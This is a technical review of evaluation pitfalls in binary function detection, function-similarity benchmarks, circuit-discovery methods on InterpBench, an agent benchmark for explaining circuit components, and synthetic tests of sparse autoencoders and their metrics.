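In 2015, Shin and colleagues introduced a neural network that decides, byte by byte, whether a function starts there. The developers of LEMNA, a method for explaining neural networks' decisions, rebuilt this network in 2018 and reported an accuracy of 99.99% at every optimization level. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct:

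$$A = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

Koo and colleagues reproduced this very high accuracy and found that it came from true negatives. The network classifies each byte separately, so every byte that doesn't start a function counts as a success if the network leaves it unmarked.

Suppose a binary has a million bytes and 2,000 function starts. A detector that reports nothing classifies 998,000 bytes correctly, so its accuracy is 99.8%, although its recall is zero. In Koo and colleagues' own test, the rebuilt network had a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 86.1%. At those rates, it would find 1,722 of the 2,000 starts, miss 278 and raise about 100 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 99.96%, only 0.16 percentage points higher than that of the detector that reports nothing.

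F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out true negatives. The same problem arises when scoring connections in a network, although this too is an inference. If a network has 262 possible connections and 18 of them are in the circuit, a method that reports none classifies about 93% of them correctly.

Alves-Foss and Venugopal found that ByteWeight's scoring script accepted function lengths that were too short and counted a function twice if two symbols referred to it. Double counting can affect all the scores, but the length rule affects only those for complete function boundaries, not the F1 scores of 0.929 to 0.997, which are for function starts.

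### Too few hard cases

A corpus can also mislead by leaving out the cases that a method handles badly. Linear-sweep disassemblers, for example, can't skip data mixed in with the instructions, but they can be perfect on programs without such data. An and colleagues cite results in which some of these tools made no errors decoding the SPEC CPU2006 programs compiled with GCC or Clang.

Andriesse, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries*, tested disassemblers on a large collection of Linux and Windows programs. According to *SoK*, they unintentionally overstated the accuracy of linear sweep because they included few programs with data in their code.

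*SoK*'s larger corpus has 295 cases of data that programmers wrote directly into the code, but they occur in only 3 of its 236 programs. On Linux, the linear-sweep tool objdump had an average precision of at least 99.9% at every optimization level. Its worst result was about 85%, on OpenSSL, which has a lot of data in its hand-written assembly files.

An average over many binaries can hide a serious weakness even when the corpus includes hard cases. If a tool scored 85% on 18 of 3,328 binaries and 100% on the rest, its average would still be 99.9%. *SoK* makes such weaknesses visible by reporting each tool's lowest score alongside its average.

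*On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* mostly agrees with Andriesse and colleagues' findings, but describes linear sweep as "incidentally highly accurate" and warns against relying on it. These studies largely agree on how linear sweep performs on a given program and differ mainly in how many programs with embedded data they tested.

### How newer benchmarks try to avoid these problems

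Some of the most careful recent benchmarks are for a related task, function similarity, in which a tool compares two binary functions and scores how likely they are to do the same thing. Security analysts use such tools to search new software for copies of functions with known vulnerabilities.

*A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier datasets for biased choices of projects, unsuitable compiler settings and faulty labels. Its main dataset, BinAtlas, has 12,453 binaries from 320 combinations of settings. All the binaries from one project are kept together, so no project appears in both the training and test sets. This prevents the overlap caused by splitting programs from one package between the two sets, although separate projects can still contain copies of the same code.

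BinAtlas also excludes functions with fewer than five basic blocks. This removes trivial functions, such as those that only store a value in a variable, but it cuts the dataset from 27.8 million functions to 7.3 million. A tool's score on BinAtlas therefore covers only about a quarter of the functions in its programs.

For a more realistic test, Shi and colleagues searched 58 firmware images from 13 manufacturers, with unknown compiler settings, for 54 vulnerable functions. The candidates were functions with the same name as a vulnerable one, plus each tool's top 100 results. Earlier researchers had often checked only the top 10. Three experts spent more than 300 hours checking over 10,000 candidates and found 1,442 true matches. The labels would still miss a renamed copy that no tool ranked in its top 100.

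In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) tested nine tools on five kinds of binary function. They split most of the data by project and discarded pairs with identical contents. One dataset comes from programming contests, where different people wrote solutions to the same problem. The table gives the AUC of four of the tools. AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5.

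| Tool | Ordinary programs, mixed settings | Firmware, different optimization | Obfuscated code | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HermesSim | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| FCatalog | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

HermesSim was almost perfect when both functions came from the same source code, even after obfuscation. But on contest solutions, it did no better than FCatalog, which doesn't use machine learning.

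Fan and colleagues describe the typical fall on contest solutions as 20–30%, but its size depends on the comparison. Compared with scores on ordinary programs with mixed settings, only HermesSim lost more than 17 points, while SAFE lost none and FCatalog improved. The amount of training data may also matter, because Fan and colleagues trained most of the tools separately for each dataset, with 1.25 million functions from ordinary programs but only 2,322 from contests. The results are good evidence that high scores on recompiled code don't carry over to independently written code, but weaker evidence of why.

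### What remains disputed

Researchers still disagree about whether learned function detectors are better than hand-written rules. On Koo and colleagues' full corpus, Ghidra had an F1 score of 96.0% and IDA Pro 93.4%. The rebuilt neural network scored 90.1%, but on a smaller set of programs, so these figures don't show which approach is better. No tool was best on all the binaries. Ghidra did better than IDA Pro on those compiled with GCC but worse on those compiled with Clang.

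Ghidra also uses information that has little to do with recognizing code. Stripped 64-bit Linux binaries usually keep error-handling records that list where most functions start. In *SoK*, with standard optimization, Ghidra found 88% of function starts on Linux when it used these records and 48% when it didn't. A high score for Ghidra on binaries that keep the records is therefore much weaker evidence of how well it would do on binaries without them.

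The scoring rules are also unsettled. GCC sometimes moves part of a function elsewhere and gives it a separate symbol, while Clang may leave the same function whole. A tool that reports one function is scored as correct on Clang's binary and wrong on GCC's, although Koo and colleagues argue that either answer is reasonable for someone studying the program. Such cases make up only 0.38% of their corpus. A more common discrepancy arises because IDA Pro is designed not to report functions it can't reach from the rest of the program. In `yes`, it left out about half of the functions, and the usual scoring counts each one as a miss.

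Corpora have grown without always becoming more varied. Of the 13 function-detection studies that *Padding Matters* lists, six used no Windows binaries. The six include Koo and colleagues' study and FunProbe, which used about 19,000 Linux binaries. Koo and colleagues propose an official corpus with several compilers. Its builders would count the repeated functions and difficult cases before anyone used it. They also propose separate scores for particular kinds of function, such as those that never return, so that a tool's failures on them are visible even when its average score is good.

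## What do scores on known circuits measure?

Most circuit-finding methods score each connection in a network, and a test condenses those scores into one number. That number partly reflects how well the method works, but it also depends on how many connections the network has, how it was trained and which ablation the test uses.

### How the methods choose connections

The methods below differ in how they decide which edges (connections between components) to keep.

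ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), the method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces the signal on one edge with its value on another input and measures how much the output changes. The usual measure, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. ACDC removes the edge if the change is below a threshold, then goes on to the next edge.

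Subnetwork probing (SP) gives each component a mask, a number that controls whether the component stays in the circuit. It learns the masks by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping many components. Edgewise SP learns a mask for each edge instead.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

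where L measures the output, a_u is u's activation on the original input, a′_u is its activation on the other input, and the last factor is the rate at which L changes with v's input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, notes that this takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas ACDC has to test edges separately.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces that single rate of change with the average of gradients computed at several points between the original input and the other one. This improves the estimate when the rate of change varies between them.

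### Counting right and wrong edges

A user can make any of these methods report more edges by loosening its threshold or penalty. At each setting, a test can compute two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{circuit edges reported}}{\text{all circuit edges}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{other edges reported}}{\text{all other edges}}$$

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. For a method that ranks edges, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random circuit edge ranks above a random edge outside the circuit.

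When few of a network's edges belong to the circuit, AUC is a poor measure of the fraction of reported edges that are correct. Suppose a network has 50 circuit edges and 1,000 others. A method that finds 90% of the circuit edges at a false-positive rate of 5% reports 45 right edges and 50 wrong ones. If the ROC curve consisted of two straight lines meeting at this point, the AUC would be 0.925, even though more than half of the reported edges are wrong. With 30,000 other edges, the same rates would give 45 right edges and 1,500 wrong ones.

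Counting the errors directly avoids this problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) does so for three methods on 16 InterpBench tasks. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per task and added 0.54 wrong ones. CircuitLasso, which favours short lists of edges, missed 1.90 and added 0.44. EAP-IG made fewer errors in total, but CircuitLasso added fewer wrong edges, and the paper treats wrong edges as more harmful than missed ones. These totals are only meaningful relative to the size of the circuits, because a method that reports no edges makes as many errors as the circuit has edges.

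### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues used edge-level AUC to compare the methods on the 16 main InterpBench tasks. ACDC did clearly better than SP, although earlier tests, mostly on circuits found by people, had not found a clear difference between the two. The table compares each of the other methods with ACDC.

| Method | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
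| Edgewise SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues call values above 0.71 large and don't count values below 0.56 as even small.

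By that standard, ACDC has a large advantage over SP but almost none over edgewise SP. Part of its advantage over SP may come from the scoring, though this is an inference. SP selects components, not edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as selected whenever SP had selected the components at both ends. SP could find exactly the right components and still lose points for edges between them that aren't in the circuit.

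The result for edgewise SP is statistically significant even though the effect is tiny, apparently because the test compared the two methods task by task. In such a paired test, a small advantage can be significant if it recurs on most tasks. The paper names a test that ignores the pairing, but several of its p-values are multiples of 1/65,536, which is what a paired test would give for 16 tasks.

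The p-values also assume that the 16 tasks are independent, which is doubtful. In eight of them, every component in the circuit had exactly the same effect when Gupta and colleagues ablated it, which suggests that the circuit has only one component. In the extreme case where these eight tasks counted as one, a paired test on the resulting nine tasks could not produce a p-value below about 0.004, ten times the reported value for SP.

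On one task, which checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every other method except EAP did better than ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work. Across 16 tasks, they found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. That doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, though the paper treats them as if they were.

### Small gradients

EAP did worst in this comparison. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models. They suggest that these may have resulted from training the models until they reached 100% on both intervention measures, and that the small gradients could explain why SP and EAP did badly.

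For example, suppose an output depends on one activation x through 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is nearly flat when x is far from zero. On the original input, x is 10 and the output is almost 1. On the other input, x is −10 and the output is almost 0, so swapping the activation changes the output by almost exactly −1. EAP multiplies the change in x, −20, by the slope at 10, which is 0.000045, and estimates an effect of −0.0009. EAP-IG instead averages the slope at ten evenly spaced points between the two values, which gives an estimate of −0.998.

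A network trained until it gives each correct answer a probability close to 1 is in a similar position. Gupta and colleagues ran EAP on tasks with categorical answers using cross-entropy, a loss that barely changes with the network's logits at such probabilities.

Small gradients don't necessarily lower AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the edges. If every estimate were a thousand times too small, the order wouldn't change. To lower AUC, the estimates have to be wrong by different factors for different edges, as they would be if some edges passed through flatter parts of the network than others. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Rerunning EAP on copies of the models saved earlier in training, when their outputs were less certain, would be one way to test it.

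If the explanation is right, EAP's low score is partly a result of how the test networks were made. But EAP also has trouble on GPT-2 small, which nobody trained to follow a circuit. Geng and colleagues found that on the indirect-object task, EAP's circuits gave the model's answer 90.5% of the time on average, compared with 98.1% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size. On InterpBench, EAP's circuits averaged 25.8% on one task and 59.1% on another, but more than 95% on the other eight. So if small gradients in SIIT models are the cause, they lower EAP's scores severely on only some tasks.

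### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Ordinary language models usually lack a labeled circuit to compare a method's circuit with, so researchers usually rely on faithfulness instead. Some methods also use faithfulness to decide which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues examined whether it can rank two circuits in the wrong order. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with circuits found by people: the indirect-object task, completing a year so that it comes after another, completing Python documentation, and completing acronyms.

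They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. Each circuit received two scores:

- Its faithfulness, F, measures how close its output distribution is to the intact model's, using KL divergence on 100 prompts. Geng and colleagues calculated F three times, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts (resampling), with averages, or with zeros.
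- Its behavioural score, Q, is the share of answers that match the intact model's on 100 different prompts, always under resampling. For the task with years, Q instead counts how often the completed year is valid.

If B is the circuit with the better behavioural score and W the one with the worse score, faithfulness misranks them when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They first made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping some components or edges of each task's known circuit for others. Then they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise SP 30 times each on every task and compared circuits found by the same method. The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked. Random ordering would misrank about half, or fewer if some pairs had equal behavioural scores.

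| Circuits compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions of known circuits, all 14 tasks | 3.7 | 8.3 | 33.0 |
| Found by the four methods, InterpBench | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| Found by the four methods, language models | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

On the language-model tasks under resampling, the rate was 13.2% for edgewise SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. The problem remained when Geng and colleagues instead measured faithfulness by the difference between the logits or probabilities of right and wrong answers, with rates of 16.4% and 17.6% respectively for the four methods together.

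Across all three kinds of ablation, faithfulness misranked 17% of InterpBench pairs and 29% of language-model pairs. InterpBench's rate is lower partly because more of its pairs are tied, and a tie can't count as a misranking. The two discovered circuits had the same behavioural score in 38% of InterpBench comparisons, compared with 15% for the language models. Without ties, the misranking rates are closer, at 27% and 34%.

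### How much the misrankings matter

Most pairs of discovered circuits that were misranked under resampling had nearly equal behavioural scores. On the language-model tasks, the median difference within misranked pairs was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 pairs differed by 5 points or more. On InterpBench, only 2 of 1,310 misranked pairs differed by that much.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A different 100 prompts could easily reverse the behavioural ranking. Chance may also help explain why EAP-IG had the highest rate on the language-model tasks, because its circuits for the indirect-object and year tasks were nearly all very good, leaving only small differences to rank.

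Zero ablation produced much larger errors. Among the edited circuits for language-model tasks, 65% of the misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points. On an InterpBench task that swaps neighbouring numbers, 72% of edited circuits got a higher faithfulness score than the labeled circuit despite having a lower behavioural score, by 61 points on average. This may be partly because SIIT permits constant contributions outside the circuit.

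However, the behavioural score is measured under resampling. When faithfulness is also measured under resampling, the two scores are more likely to agree because they use the same kind of ablation. The higher rates for averages and zeros show that these ablations give different results from resampling, but not which is right. If Geng and colleagues had measured the behavioural score under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable one. They acknowledge that their results concern behaviour, not which circuit is the model's real mechanism.

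### Restoring some of the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, and this change may disrupt one circuit less than another even if the first is not a better account of the intact model.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs of discovered or reference circuits whose behavioural scores differed by at least 0.5 points and which faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, left both circuits unchanged, and recalculated faithfulness. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, starting with about 80% of the available groups and going down to 5%. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

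They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough. This selection was typically a single group of about 17 connections leading into one component.

This shows that the ranking can depend on a small part of the surrounding network. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original error, because Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. If each of the 50 attempts had an independent one-in-ten chance of reversing the order, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Running the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would be a useful negative control. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, the 96 successes would show only that close rankings are easy to change.

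### Testing explanations of components

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for this second step called AgenticInterpBench, with 84 InterpBench circuits and 163 labeled components. An agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives the network, the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component, give it one of five tags and work out what task the circuit performs.

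Khan and colleagues wrote the labels by tracing each component back to the line of the RASP program that it carries out. Three of the tags apply to MLPs:

- An indicator detects a property of a token, such as whether it is "x".
- A mapper transforms the value at each position separately.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.

The other two apply to attention heads. An aggregator summarizes several positions, for example by computing a fraction, and a router moves content from one position to another.

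Khan and colleagues' own agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, HyVE can propose another role, up to a total of three per component. They ran HyVE with four language models. Two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

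They also tested three of the models on a circuit for adding three numbers, which other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table shows how many of the circuit's ten components each model described correctly.

| Language model | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Llama components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 |
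| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

Gemini identified the most tasks on the built networks but did worst on Llama. It often inferred that a component affected the answer because its activations were related to the answer, but ablating some of these components had little effect. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but tests on small networks with few idle components may miss this kind of mistake.

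### How far could an agent get by guessing?

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could tag 64% of the components correctly without examining any network. Each tag belongs to only one type of component, so an agent that called every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right about 72 of the 120 MLPs and 32 of the 43 heads. Qwen scored only 3 points higher than this, and Claude scored 15 points higher.

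An agent can also infer many tasks from the examples. For instance, an agent that sees 2, 3 and 5 become 4, 9 and 25 can tell that the network squares numbers. HyVE's instructions tell the agent to trust the examples if they conflict with what it has found in the network. Because the circuits have fewer than two components on average, describing the task often comes close to describing the component.

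Khan and colleagues' comparison with Claude Code, a general programming agent, supports this concern. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 of the tasks. It made a causal intervention in only 15, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network in 4. Yet it identified 76.7% of the tasks, the same percentage as HyVE with the same model.

HyVE does benefit from studying the networks. With Claude, it identified 75% of tasks, but only 57% without its observation stage and 65% without its validation stage. With GPT-5.4, the losses were much smaller, from 63% to 59% and 60%. But HyVE could still run experiments without the observation stage and look at activations without the validation stage, so neither result measures how well it would do by guessing alone. A negative control could measure this by keeping the examples and component names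 but substituting a network trained on something else, so that any score an agent achieved would come from guessing.

Memorization is harder to rule out. Khan and colleagues excluded the indirect-object models because language models may have read about that circuit, and they argue that the variety of the remaining tasks reduces the risk. But the programs for those tasks are public, and InterpBench's edge labels can be downloaded. The paper reports no test of whether the language models already knew the programs. Memorization may hardly matter for most tasks, since an agent that can guess the program from five examples doesn't need to remember it.

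### Near-identical programs

Many of the programs are also very similar. Judging from their descriptions, about 50 of the 84 apply a fixed function to each token separately. One subtracts 1 from each number and another subtracts a constant. Two compute the fraction of tokens that are "x" and differ only in input length. Tan and colleagues counted repeated circuits, but nobody seems to have measured how many programs are near-copies or how much near-copies affect the scores of circuit-finding methods and agents.

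If a method learns from some cases before it is tested on others, repetition could let it score well by memorizing, as with the GNU corpus. Tan and colleagues trained such a method, and they kept related cases together when they split the data. ACDC and EAP analyze each network from scratch, so they can't memorize circuits in this way. For them, repetition only gives one kind of program more weight in the average.

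Similar programs can still be informative, because each has its own trained network. Two of Geng and colleagues' ten InterpBench tasks swap neighbouring elements, and their labeled circuits have the same number of edges. Under zero ablation, faithfulness ranked an edited circuit wrongly against the labeled one in 72% of cases for one network and 15% for the other. Unless the two programs differ more than their descriptions suggest, much of that gap comes from chance variation in training. A benchmark with one network per program can't separate this variation from task difficulty.

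## Can invented features test sparse autoencoders?

Researchers can test a method for finding features, the concepts a network represents, by inventing some features, mixing them into artificial activations and checking whether the method recovers them. Such tests have exposed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular method, and in the metrics researchers use to compare SAEs. A good result is harder to interpret, because the artificial data are built on the same assumption about features as SAEs.

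### How an SAE is trained

An SAE is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as sums of a few directions, each hoped to stand for one concept. Its hidden units are called latents. For an activation x, it computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, W_enc, determines how strongly each latent fires, and the function σ sets most latents to zero. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is one latent's direction. The SAE adds up these directions, weighted by how strongly the latents fire, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

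$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

where S is a penalty for using many latents and λ sets its weight.

Some designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs also train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages those latents to learn general concepts. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next.

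Nothing in the loss mentions concepts. Developers hope that the few directions that reconstruct an activation well will be the network's own features, but as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, point out, nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, many of them collected in a benchmark called SAEBench:

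- Sparse probing picks the k latents most informative about a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a simple classifier on them. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one called sae-probes uses 113.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
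- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most for recognizing one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this does more damage to that class's classifier than to classifiers for related classes.
- Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe what makes a latent fire and another to predict, from the description, when it will fire on new text.
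- RAVEL edits latents to change one thing the model says about an entity, such as which country a city is in, and checks that other answers stay the same.

### Building activations from known features

Early tests used toy data, often with fewer than ten independent features. In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues generated activations from known sparse features and found that SAEs could recover those features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test and recovered the features almost perfectly when the SAE had enough latents and the right sparsity penalty.

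Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test. Their standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They generate each activation as follows:

1. Each feature has a fixed direction, which began as a random vector of length 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the directions slightly to reduce overlap. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour still averages about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.
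2. The generator decides which features fire. The most common have a base probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, with weak random correlations between features.
3. The generator applies the rules of a hierarchy. It contains 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees of 85. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time, much as an animal may be a dog or a bird but not both.
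4. Each firing feature gets a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5. Any negative value becomes zero. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
5. The generator adds everything up:

$$x = D^\top c + b$$

Each row of D is one feature's direction, c holds the strengths, and b is a constant offset. On average, about 34 of the 16,384 strengths are above zero. The SAE trains on x and never receives D or c.

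Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

### Scoring an SAE against the true features

The first of two main scores tests the decoder. A matching algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity of the pairs:

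$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{(i,j)} \left| w_j^\top d_i \right|$$

Here w_j is latent j's direction scaled to length 1, d_i is the direction of the feature paired with it, and M is the number of pairs. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the score is an average of cosine similarities.

The second score tests when the latents fire. It is the average F1 score over all latents, with each latent treated as a detector for the feature it resembles most.

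An invented example shows why both scores are needed in addition to reconstruction. Suppose there are three features, "animal", "dog" and "bird", at right angles to each other. "Animal" always has strength 3, and the other two have strength 4 and fire only together with "animal". An SAE has learned three latents with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C = (0.6, 0, 0.8). On ten activations, it behaves like this:

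| Activation | Number of cases | True features | Latent that fires | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 4 | animal | A, at strength 3 | (3, 0, 0) |
| (3, 4, 0) | 3 | animal, dog | B, at strength 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| (3, 0, 4) | 3 | animal, bird | C, at strength 5 | (3, 0, 4) |

This SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly using only one latent for each, while an average of 1.6 true features are active. Its training loss could therefore be lower than that of an SAE that had learned the three features exactly.

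The best matching is A with "animal", B with "dog" and C with "bird". Their similarities are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the MCC is 0.87. B and C fire exactly when their features are present, so their F1 scores are 1. But A fires in only 4 of the 10 cases where "animal" is present. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57, which lowers the average F1 score to 0.86. Researchers call this kind of error feature absorption, because the latents for specific concepts have absorbed the general one.

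### How well SAEs recover the features

None of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect those features, although the classifiers were trained with labels and the SAEs were not.

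Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the same features overlap more by packing them into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved, but they recovered the features less well. They had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs one latent per feature. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so recovery was possible. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE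 designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The two groups disagree about which designs are best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka recovered the features slightly less well than BatchTopK and much less well than TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK on the same benchmark and didn't test TopK. The groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so either paper's ranking may partly reflect its training settings.

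### Checking the metrics

Known features can also show whether the indirect measures give the right SAEs higher scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench in three ways. Chanin had helped develop both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

The first check was to score the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, five times with different random seeds. The last column of the table shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be statistically reliable. The TPP value in that column comes from applying Chanin's formula to the standard deviation.

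| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest difference TPP can reliably detect is larger than its mean score, so a single run at this setting gives almost no evidence about which of two similar SAEs is better.

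Chanin then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction and sae-probes scores improved steadily. TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more, and SCR scores fell for two of the four even at the standard setting of N = 10. Taken literally, the falling TPP and SCR scores mean that training made the SAEs worse. This gives reason to doubt the two metrics but doesn't prove them wrong, because nobody knows how good the SAEs really were at each stage.

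The metrics were even less informative about similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of these measured basic properties such as reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL's main score.

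### Comparing the metrics with ground truth

For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and wrote artificial versions of the sparse probing, TPP and SCR tasks. A probing task might be to determine whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both firing. Some probing tasks combine features because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to several features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. The TPP tasks use groups of four sibling features, and the SCR tasks use pairs of features from different trees.

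The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the SAEs' MCC. A correlation of 1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the reverse order. The settings are k = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing, and N = 10, 100 and 500 for the other two metrics.

| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
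| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP was unrelated to MCC at its standard setting of N = 10, and its correlation with the F1 score was −0.69. At higher N, it agreed better with MCC but still ranked SAEs in roughly the opposite order to F1. SCR did reasonably well at N = 10, but at N = 500 it tended to give better SAEs lower scores.

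Chanin also built a perfect SAE, an oracle whose latents are the 4,096 most common features and always fire correctly. Even at N = 10, SCR scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the oracle. This is worse than a weak correlation, because developers who chose SAEs by SCR score could reject a perfect one.

Sparse probing for single features at k = 16 was so easy that it didn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every SAE scored above 99%, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may be why the correlation drops at that setting.

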